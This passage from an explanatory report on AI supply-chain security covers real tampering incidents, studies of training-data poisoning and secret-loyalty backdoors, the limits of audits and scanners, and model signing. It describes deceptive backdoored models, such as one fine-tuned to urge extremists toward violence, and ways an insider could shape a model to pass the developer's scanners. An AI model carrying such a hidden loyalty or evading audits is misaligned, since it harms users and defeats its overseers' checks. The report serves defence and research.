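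Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that these details come from one side and that the intern had not responded to them. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three of the named witnesses and found that all had interned at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of a video-generation project that was allegedly targeted. These checks help establish who the witnesses are but do not confirm what was in the code.

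If the colleagues are right, the case suggests that even crude sabotage can be hard to catch. Noise and reversed updates do damage results, and the team did see strange failures. But large training jobs often fail for innocent reasons, and the alleged scripts imitated unreliable hardware, so engineers could have seen the symptoms for months without suspecting a person. On either account, the effect was wasted computing time and spoiled experiments. Nobody has alleged that he gave a released model hidden behaviour.

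A similar act has since led to a criminal conviction in China. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a court had sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. It was Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model.

### Grok's prompt and DeepSeek's training data

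The clearest public case of tampering that changed a model's behaviour involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The change did not involve training. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the bot around the clock.

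In a similar incident that February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI attributed these to a faulty update in the code around the model, so the episode counts as a software error rather than tampering.

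Users noticed the May change within hours because it affected ordinary conversations in public. xAI could also undo it by editing a text file, whereas a developer that finds a backdoor in the weights may have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

The evidence is thinner that outsiders poisoned the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. In early 2025, a post from 0Din, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, described text that a well-known jailbreaker (someone who writes prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules) had planted in public code repositories. A short prompt referring to the text set off unsafe behaviour in R1 even with web search turned off, so the model had apparently absorbed the text in training.

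Poisoning by this route is plausible, but the report shows only that R1 responded to the prompt, not that the planted text caused the response. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that it included the planted text. There is also no copy of R1 trained without the text for comparison, and a prompt written in the style of known jailbreaks might have worked on that copy too.

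### Older packages and model files

Attackers had reached machine-learning tools before 2026. For five days in December 2022, people who installed the test version of PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, could receive a malicious package named torchtriton that stole files and keys. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a library for training image-recognition models, and PyPI published an analysis of the attack. Both packages ran on machines that trained models and could have altered the loss calculation, but the attackers wanted keys and computing time.

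Model files have carried malware too. In 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, with files that could run code on the computer that opened them. The malware attacks the user's machine, and the weights in the same file may be normal. Safer file formats prevent such code from running.

Researchers have also shown that altered weights can spread the same way. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon while answering most other questions as before. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's. Mithril did this as a demonstration and announced it, but anyone could download the altered weights.

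### What the public cases can show

| Kind of incident | Case | How long it lasted | Change to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or exposed credentials | OpenAI, through Axios | One signing job on 31 March 2026 | None reported |
| Stolen or exposed credentials | OpenAI, through TanStack | Began 11 May 2026; OpenAI gives no duration | None reported |
| Stolen or exposed credentials | Mistral's client libraries | About three hours | None reported |
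| Stolen or exposed credentials | LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes (maintainers) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | None reported |
| Stolen or exposed credentials | LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 40 minutes for container images | None reported |
| Disrupted training | ByteDance | Ten days (the intern) or more than four months (his colleagues) | Research models only |
| Altered behaviour | Grok, May 2025 | Hours | None; the prompt changed |
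| Altered behaviour | DeepSeek R1 | Unknown | Possible, through poisoned data; unproven |
| Altered weights | Language model used by LlamaGen | From March 2024, by the colleagues' account | Alleged |
| Altered weights | Mithril's edited GPT-J-6B | Until its removal from Hugging Face | Yes, as a demonstration |

Almost every case was discovered because its effects were easy to notice. Stolen credentials turned up in use, training jobs crashed, and Grok gave bizarre answers to thousands of people. A careful backdoor would cause none of these signs, so the list is a better guide to which attacks people notice than to which attacks happen.

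A lack of public cases is more reassuring the more likely it is that a case would have become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that an attacker has altered a leading model's weights. Hearing nothing should lower that belief to about 2% if the public would have heard about such an attack nine times out of ten, but only to about 18% if the public would have heard one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but the first situation resembles crude sabotage that ruins a model, and the second resembles a hidden backdoor placed by a state. A list of public cases would have omitted Sunburst for nearly ten months after SolarWinds began building it into Orion.

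The criminals behind the 2026 package attacks appear to have had little interest in models' behaviour. They took credentials, which they could sell or use the same day. But a state that wanted a secretly loyal model could start with the same stolen credentials.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what they checked. After both of its incidents, OpenAI said it had compared its published apps against what it meant to release. None of the companies in the table has described a similar check of its weights.

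## Would tests of the finished model reveal the tampering?

If tests could reliably reveal tampering in a finished model, a developer would have much less need to protect every step of training, because it could test the weights just before release and reject a model that failed. The more tampering such tests miss, the more the developer has to rely on controlling and recording the training process.

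In a black-box test, auditors send the model prompts and study its answers. In a white-box test, they also examine its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Black-box tests in particular can miss a backdoor, because the auditors may never happen to use its trigger.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text it takes to install a backdoor during pretraining. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on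 half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. They measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

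With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the same 250 documents were enough, at only 0.00016% of its training tokens. By the paper's count, the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne used a lower figure of 287,000 in their calculation about data filters, but even with the corrected figure, the poison is less than 0.001% of a large dataset.

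The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model refused as usual, and it scored about as well on standard tests as a model trained only on clean data.

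Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in leading models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters. More complex behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages work only in certain situations, may take more examples. The models backdoored during pretraining also never went through realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can go unnoticed than that an outsider can control a released product.

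### Auditing a model for a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect behavior more harmful than gibberish. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion, 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The tampered models encouraged users to take extreme action, such as political violence, if those users already held extreme views and the action would help one particular politician. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

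The training set of 60,237 synthetic conversations included many in which the model refused because the user was not an extremist or supported a different politician. On new test conversations, the loyalty activated about 70% of the time at every model size. It activated in at most 2.5% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and at most 1% of those about the wrong politician. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals, those rates were 22% and 19%, respectively. An attacker who includes refusals therefore makes auditors less likely to find the behaviour by accident.

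Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of prompting the models into revealing themselves:

- asking directly about the loyalty
- writing the start of the model's reply, so that it had to continue a confession
- doing the same inside what looked like a private notepad
- dropping the chat format and having the model continue plain text
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

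They also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that generates scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model. They repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Loyalty found by the five prompting methods | Loyalty found by Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | None |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | None |
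| 3 | Also which users activate the loyalty | 0% | None |
| 4 | The politician, but not which users | 0–17%, depending on method and model | Scores close to those of untampered models |
| 5 | Both | 18% (7-billion model) | 40–50% of conversations |

Knowing which users to imitate did not help auditors who didn't know which politician the model served. Once they knew the politician, the five methods together succeeded in 7, 5 and 9 of 150 attempts on the small, medium and large models. At level 5, the auditors already had the answer and only had to confirm it. Even then, an untampered 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers more often than the tampered version, in 70% of Petri's conversations compared with 40%.

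Leading questions can also produce false confessions. An automated judge flagged 106 answers from the five prompting methods as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 after reading them.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the conversations were poisoned. The loyalty still activated in 56–65% of test conversations. They then asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each of 100 random conversations from each dataset was as training data, without any hint about loyalties or politicians. Among the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the 12.5% dataset, 3 of 5 in the 6.25% dataset and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% dataset.

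These counts are small, and they measure how often an alarm was right, not how much poison the monitor caught. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of them. That is enough to start an investigation, but not to clean a dataset. The poison was also blatant, with an assistant encouraging extremists. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, only about one token in 600,000 was poisoned, so a sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poison, and a developer would have to scan the whole dataset.

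Lamerton and Roger used only black-box methods in their audits. The loyalty also activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own test set, so some audits may have failed because the behaviour barely worked there. A loyalty that worked in more settings would be more useful to an attacker, but it might also be easier to find.

### Scanners, probes and blind audits

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues that much of the recent work on detection builds on, found that backdoors in language models could survive safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)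 reports that more specialised training has since removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

The best result for finding a tampered model without knowing its trigger comes from Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on models' tendency to memorise training examples. The scanner has the model generate text freely, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them changes the model's outputs and activations in the way a trigger would. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

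Microsoft tested the scanner on backdoors with a fixed output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a model whose trigger was a user's obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that this model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the scanner's sampling step, but the later steps depend on sampling to find something.

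In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set of roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make the model misbehave but are unrelated to the backdoor.

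A simpler method, tested by Hughes and colleagues, did better. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the experiment shows only that an auditor can recognise a trigger that is already among the candidates. Trying every token individually is feasible, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, and some triggers are a topic or a writing style with no fixed wording. Most of the models were also trained on data that was 10% poisoned, far more than Souly and colleagues needed to install a backdoor.

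An auditor may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also set off the backdoors it tested, but Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. Training probably explains the difference. An attacker can make the trigger more exact by including near misses with normal answers in the training data, as Lamerton and Roger did with their refusals.

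White-box methods score highest, but mostly on the easier problem of detecting when a trigger is in use. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In experiments on sleeper-agent models, probes detected when the model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The probes could be trained without examples of the trigger, but they work only when someone uses it, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in service than for clearing it before release. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody has established whether the result holds for models trained to evade such probes.

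*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into more interpretable parts. In models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some of these parts almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without it. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so the method helps explain a backdoor that someone has already found.

In a blind audit, one team trains a model with a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, interpretability tools of this kind could recover the hidden objective, while direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

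| Method | Tested on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Fixed-output backdoors, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Activation probes | Sleeper-agent models | AUROC above 99% | Depend on the chosen threshold |
| Gradient search | ToxScreen models | No real triggers | Found unrelated jailbreaks |
| Five prompting methods, politician unknown | Secretly loyal Qwen models | 0% | 0% after human review |

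Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) describe a method that compares a model's answers with safe ones in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. They report an 85% detection rate with no false alarms and call the method the first practical solution, but they tested it on only one public model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might close some of these gaps, but there are mathematical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals in secret. It can do so with the kind of signature that Ana used for her software:

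1. The company generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a mechanism to the model that treats a few insignificant digits of each application as a signature on the rest, and checks it with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it decides as usual.
4. A customer who pays the company receives the right digits.

The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one that triggers the backdoor. The method works on any model, but it guarantees secrecy only against black-box tests. Someone who examined the weights might notice the added mechanism.

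A second proof covers auditors who have the weights and the training data. Here the company runs the agreed training program on unaltered data and tampers only with the program's random numbers, drawing them from a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. To tell the tampered model from a clean one, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

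The proof assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers, that the auditor has realistic computing power and that the underlying problem is hard to solve. It applies to two simple kinds of model built on random features, not to large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is "impossible", but this is true only in that no efficient test can catch every backdoor. A scanner can still find one left by a careless attacker.

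*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data cannot get this kind of protection. Suppose a model learns a secret trigger rule from 10,000 examples that the attacker labelled according to that rule. An auditor with 10,000 examples labelled in the same way could run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker's model.

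Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models detected it with 86–94% accuracy and the auditor's with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

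The theorem assumes the auditor has labelled examples of the trigger, which a real auditor lacks. Kaneko did get usable examples from an existing search tool when the trigger required up to eight separate strings in one prompt, but at ten strings most runs failed. The tool was also given the output that the backdoored model would produce.

An intruder inside the pipeline does not face the same restriction. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, so that auditors could not elicit the hidden behaviour even with full access. Someone able to swap weights could in principle deliver a model like that, so tests of the finished model are weakest against attackers with the most access.

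### Do defenders have the advantage?

Souly and colleagues argue that defenders benefit from moving second. The attacker must choose the poison in advance, while the defender can inspect the dataset and the trained model afterwards and adapt the tests to what they find. The defender can also run the model privately as often as necessary, and needs only one convincing sign of tampering to stop a release.

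Acting second gives the defender an advantage against someone who plants text on the web and then waits, because the poison stays in the saved dataset and scanners written years later can still search for it. It helps less against other attackers. Altered loss code can create poisoned examples in memory and leave the dataset clean. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data before the audit, and that the auditor of an open model may never have had it. An insider who knows which scanner the developer uses can run it on a tampered model and adjust the model until it passes. An attacker who swaps the weights after the audit has the advantage of acting second.

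Defenders might also list the governments, companies and politicians that a tampered model could be serving, since only a limited number would be worth serving. Lamerton and Roger consider testing every suspect on the list with every condition that might activate the loyalty, but judge this too expensive even for a fairly short list. With 100 suspects, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations. A large developer could probably afford that. It would be harder to make sure that the right pair is on the list, and to distinguish a tampered model from an untampered one that happens to look loyal.

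### Keeping old checkpoints for later audits

A developer can preserve some of the advantage of moving second by keeping old checkpoints and re-examining them when better tools exist. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint, including intermediate ones, and keeping signed records of the results. They also discuss saving a snapshot at every training step, but warn that it would probably take too much storage.

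Keeping a selection of checkpoints is more practical than keeping them all. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would need 2,000 terabytes. Searching for backdoors requires only the weights. Rerunning part of the training can expose a change even if nobody knows the trigger, but it also requires the optimizer state, which would at least triple the storage needed.

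Stored checkpoints become especially useful once someone finds a trigger. The developer can test it on a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then on one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With a thousand checkpoints, about ten tests would locate a point where the backdoor started working. The developer could then look at the data, code and staff access from that period, and perhaps restart training from an earlier checkpoint.

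The stored files also need protection. An intruder who can replace old checkpoints can remove the evidence, so the developer has to hash each checkpoint when saving it and keep the hashes where the intruder cannot reach them. Discovering the tampering late does not help people who have already relied on the model. Better scanners might find a signature check added to the weights, as in the bank example. They would not expose a backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in the random numbers used for training, unless somebody solved the underlying mathematical problem or obtained the attacker's key.

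## What does a signature on model weights prove?

A valid signature on model weights shows that someone in control of a particular key or account approved those exact files. If an intruder replaces the weights after signing, the signature check fails, even if the replacement would have passed every audit. But an intruder who alters the weights before signing gets a valid signature on the altered version, as happened with SolarWinds' Orion software.

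### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature file that sits beside the model, so publishers do not have to change the weight files. The process has five steps:

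1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer files, which control how the model cuts text into tokens. Large models store their weights in several files, called shards.
2. The tool lists each file's name and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, either with a key that the publisher keeps or through Sigstore, a public signing service.
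4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, the tool also records the signing in a public log and puts proof of the entry in the signature file.
5. Before loading the model, the user's tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

With Sigstore, publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that the publisher creates a new key pair for each signature and logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that login and is often valid for only 10 minutes. After signing, the publisher no longer needs the private key. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires because the signature file includes the proof from the log.

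Nobody can delete entries from the log unnoticed, so a publisher can search it for signatures it did not make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this as a defence against a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name. The defence works only if somebody at the company monitors the log.

Suppose Ana releases a toy model with three files. Two are weight shards containing "hello" and "world", and the third is a settings file containing "abc". Her manifest lists the files' hashes, which begin 2cf24dba, 486ea462 and ba7816bf. She signs the manifest as ana@example.com, and Ben sets his tool to accept only that identity.

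| What an attacker does | Signature on manifest | File hashes | Signer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "hello" to "Hello" | Valid | First shard now gives 185f8db3 | Ana | Rejected |
| Adds a file containing "test" | Valid | 9f86d081 is not in the manifest | Ana | Rejected |
| Changes a shard, then signs a new manifest as anna@example.com | Valid | All match | Not Ana | Rejected |
| Puts back an older model that Ana signed | Valid | All match | Ana | Accepted |

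The third attack fails only because Ben knew which identity to expect. If he had copied the identity from the attacker's download page, his tool would have accepted the model. Mithril relied on the same kind of mistake when it uploaded its edited GPT-J-6B under a name one letter away from the real developer's.

Removing a file also makes the check fail. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows this by deleting the settings file from a signed IBM model. It also explains why Ana should sign one manifest instead of each file. If she signed the files separately, an attacker could combine shards from two of her releases, and every file would pass.

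Hashing takes nearly all the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed it on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1 second |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

Signing added about half a second, and checking the signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. The jump between the first two models happens because the disk becomes the bottleneck once the files no longer fit in memory. For a single 1-terabyte file, hashing took 13 minutes and saving took 69, so a developer could hash each stored checkpoint in modest extra time.

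### Checking again when the model loads

Checking a signature at download can't detect later changes to the files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends checking right after download and again just before the model is loaded into memory. Google adds that developers should check a model before training it further.

Serving systems often skip these checks. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, open-source software for running models on clusters of machines. The cluster can verify the signature on a serving program before starting it, but the program's weights usually arrive afterwards from separate storage, so the check doesn't cover them. An intruder who can write to that storage can replace the weights without changing any signed program.

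Kliukovkin proposed that the operator put the approved hash in the serving settings, and that the component that downloads the weights stop if their hash does not match it. The component would also have to stop when the signature file is missing, since an intruder could delete that file. For 140 GB of weights, a plain download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived changed that by less than 0.1%, but hashing it in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes. The KServe community was still reviewing the design in July 2026.

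Listing the approved hash also stops the fourth attack on Ana's model, in which an intruder brings back an old release. The intruder might want that release because it has a known weakness, and a signature check alone would accept it.

Even with this design, another program that shares the storage could change the files after the check, and restarting only the model server would load the changed files without checking them again. An operator can reduce this risk by making the files read-only and hashing them again at each restart. Checking weights that are already in use is harder, because serving software may split and rearrange them across several GPUs. The operator would then need a second approved hash for that arrangement. OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) describes early work on moving hashing and signing from ordinary processors to GPUs, which could make frequent checks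 more practical.

A customer who uses the model over the internet receives only answers, so they have no file to hash. They have to rely on the operator's records, or on trusted hardware that reports what the operator loaded.

The approved files must include more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on the templates that wrap a user's text before the model reads it. Signing the weights alone did not stop it. Signing and checking the whole bundle, including the templates, would stop it, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as code that anyone may adjust.

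### Quantized and merged copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, often made by someone else, rather than the files the developer signed. The copy's hash necessarily differs from the original's, as does the hash of a fine-tuned model or a merged one, which combines the weights of several models. CoSAI therefore calls for a new signature on every derived copy.

A signature on a quantized copy of a model identifies who made the copy but doesn't show whether they made it honestly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can add a backdoor during quantization and sign the result. To rule this out, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare hashes.

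Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. Two contained no suitable file. Outsiders could in principle obtain the original weights and any extra data used in the conversion for 148 of the other 198. But none of the 198 recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and only 19 gave the version of the conversion program.

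The omission matters because conversion involves rounding. To calculate a × b + c, some processors round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This tiny difference can change how the converter scales a block of weights, and therefore the stored file.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four collections that did publish their inputs. Following the published descriptions, they matched one. After they supplied the compiler's rounding setting and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs, and five on Arm processors. Cesarano and Monperrus are therefore right that others can repeat a conversion, but usually only if the converter records more than most do now. The fix appears to have little downside. In one test, one compiler setting made the output identical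 on both types of processor, and the model's perplexity rose by only 0.06%.

A matching conversion does not show that the original weights are safe. An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them, and a correct conversion will reproduce the harmful quantized model.

### File formats that run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, is the best-known model file format that can run code when opened. PyTorch has long used it for weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. A malicious file can use such a call to steal passwords before the model is used.

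Safetensors is a safer format. Its files start with a list of each weight block's name, shape and position, and the rest is plain numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, and the numbers themselves could contain a backdoor.

A user should check the signature before opening the file, since checking a pickle file after loading it is too late. Even then, a valid signature shows only who published the code, so CoSAI suggests that an organisation might ban pickle files altogether. Converting old files to a safer format is also risky, because attackers have targeted conversion services, as Meiklejohn and colleagues note.

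*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face was the only model hub in its comparison with active, documented scanning for malware and dangerous pickle files. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub relied on restricted file formats, while PyTorch Hub ran whatever Python code a model's repository contained.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large hubs in signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs all checkpoints of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Google's Kaggle that signs models automatically when users upload them.

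These are exceptions. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of models. The studies predate OMS, so the share may have risen. The Python package registry PyPI had a similar experience and dropped its older signature system in 2023, partly because users could not verify many of the signatures.

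Checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that operators still had to set up checks by hand on the path from storage to the model server. An add-on from Red Hat can check OMS signatures before a model starts, but only if an operator has switched it on, and it does not control the download. A signature that nobody checks offers no protection when the model loads, though investigators can use it later to find out which copy was genuine.

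### Tampering before the signature

Google's case for model signing depends on the training infrastructure being uncompromised. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the software equivalent, the build system. SolarWinds' own release process then signed the tampered file, so CoSAI is wrong to cite the attack as an example of a leaked signing key. A key that expired after 10 minutes would not have stopped the attack, and a public log would have shown a normal Orion release, signed by the right company at the expected time.

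Meiklejohn and colleagues trace Sigstore's creation to the SolarWinds attack, but a Sigstore signature would not have stopped that attack, because the intruders altered Orion before SolarWinds signed it. A signature would help against an intruder who replaced Orion on the download site, or who swapped a model's weights after signing. It would not help against poisoned data or altered loss code, which affect the weights before the developer signs them in good faith.

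Signing earlier shortens the time that model weights are unprotected. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its public signature does not cover the time the weights spend in optimisation and packaging. A developer that signed each checkpoint as it was saved could also detect whether a stored checkpoint had been swapped during the run. The developer would still need other records to show that honest training had produced the checkpoint.

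### Who controls the key, and who approves a release

Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can use it until users stop trusting that key, which is why OpenAI replaced its app certificates twice in 2026. Developers can keep the key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the computer attached to the device may still be able to request signatures, but cannot take the key and use it elsewhere.

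With Sigstore, an intruder needs a login instead of a key, and that login may belong to a person or an automated job. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the instructions for a version of the signing tool, shows how a signature can identify the GitHub workflow that made it. Users could then reject a model that an employee had signed from a laptop. By contrast, IBM tells users to expect the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. This looks like a shared address, so the public log probably would not show which employee had used it.

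A developer can also require more than one approval. The training system could sign the final checkpoint's manifest, the safety team could sign the same manifest after testing the model, and the serving system could refuse any model without both signatures. An insider on the release team, acting alone, could not then swap the weights. If the developer quantized the model after testing, the safety team would have to test and sign the quantized copy too.

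Requiring two approvals helps only if an intruder cannot obtain both. In October, LiteLLM's attacker obtained both using tokens stolen from two engineers. Separate hardware devices would have made that harder. The approvers also need to compare the file's hash with the one from the test, or they may approve whatever file the release system gives them.

### Signatures that must last for years

An investigator may need to check a model's signature long after the model is released, perhaps when a new scanner finds a backdoor. By then the cryptography behind the signature may be easier to break. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key for the signature methods most widely used today. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published standards for cryptography designed to resist such computers.

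The usual model signatures share this weakness. Sigstore's default is ECDSA P-256, a widely used method based on elliptic curves, and securesign's instructions allow only keys of this family on hardware devices. Neither is part of the newer standards. Anyone who learned to forge ECDSA signatures could sign altered weights in a developer's name and pass them off as an old release.

Developers can prepare by re-signing their existing manifests with a newer method while the old signatures are still trustworthy. They should also keep dated copies of the hashes in several places, because a forger would then have to change all of them.

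If the hash function itself failed, new signatures on the old hashes would not be enough. An attacker who could build two weight files with the same hash could get the harmless one signed and then deliver the other. The developer would have to hash the original files again with a stronger function, so it needs to keep the weights as well as their hashes.

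## What does a signed record of training prove?

A signature on finished weights identifies who approved them, but not how the developer made them. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what inputs a file was made. For a model, it ties the hash of the weights to the hashes of the data, the code and the starting checkpoint. Anyone who relies on the record still has to trust the system that wrote it. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages with valid provenance records by running their own code inside the project's real release system.

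### What the record contains

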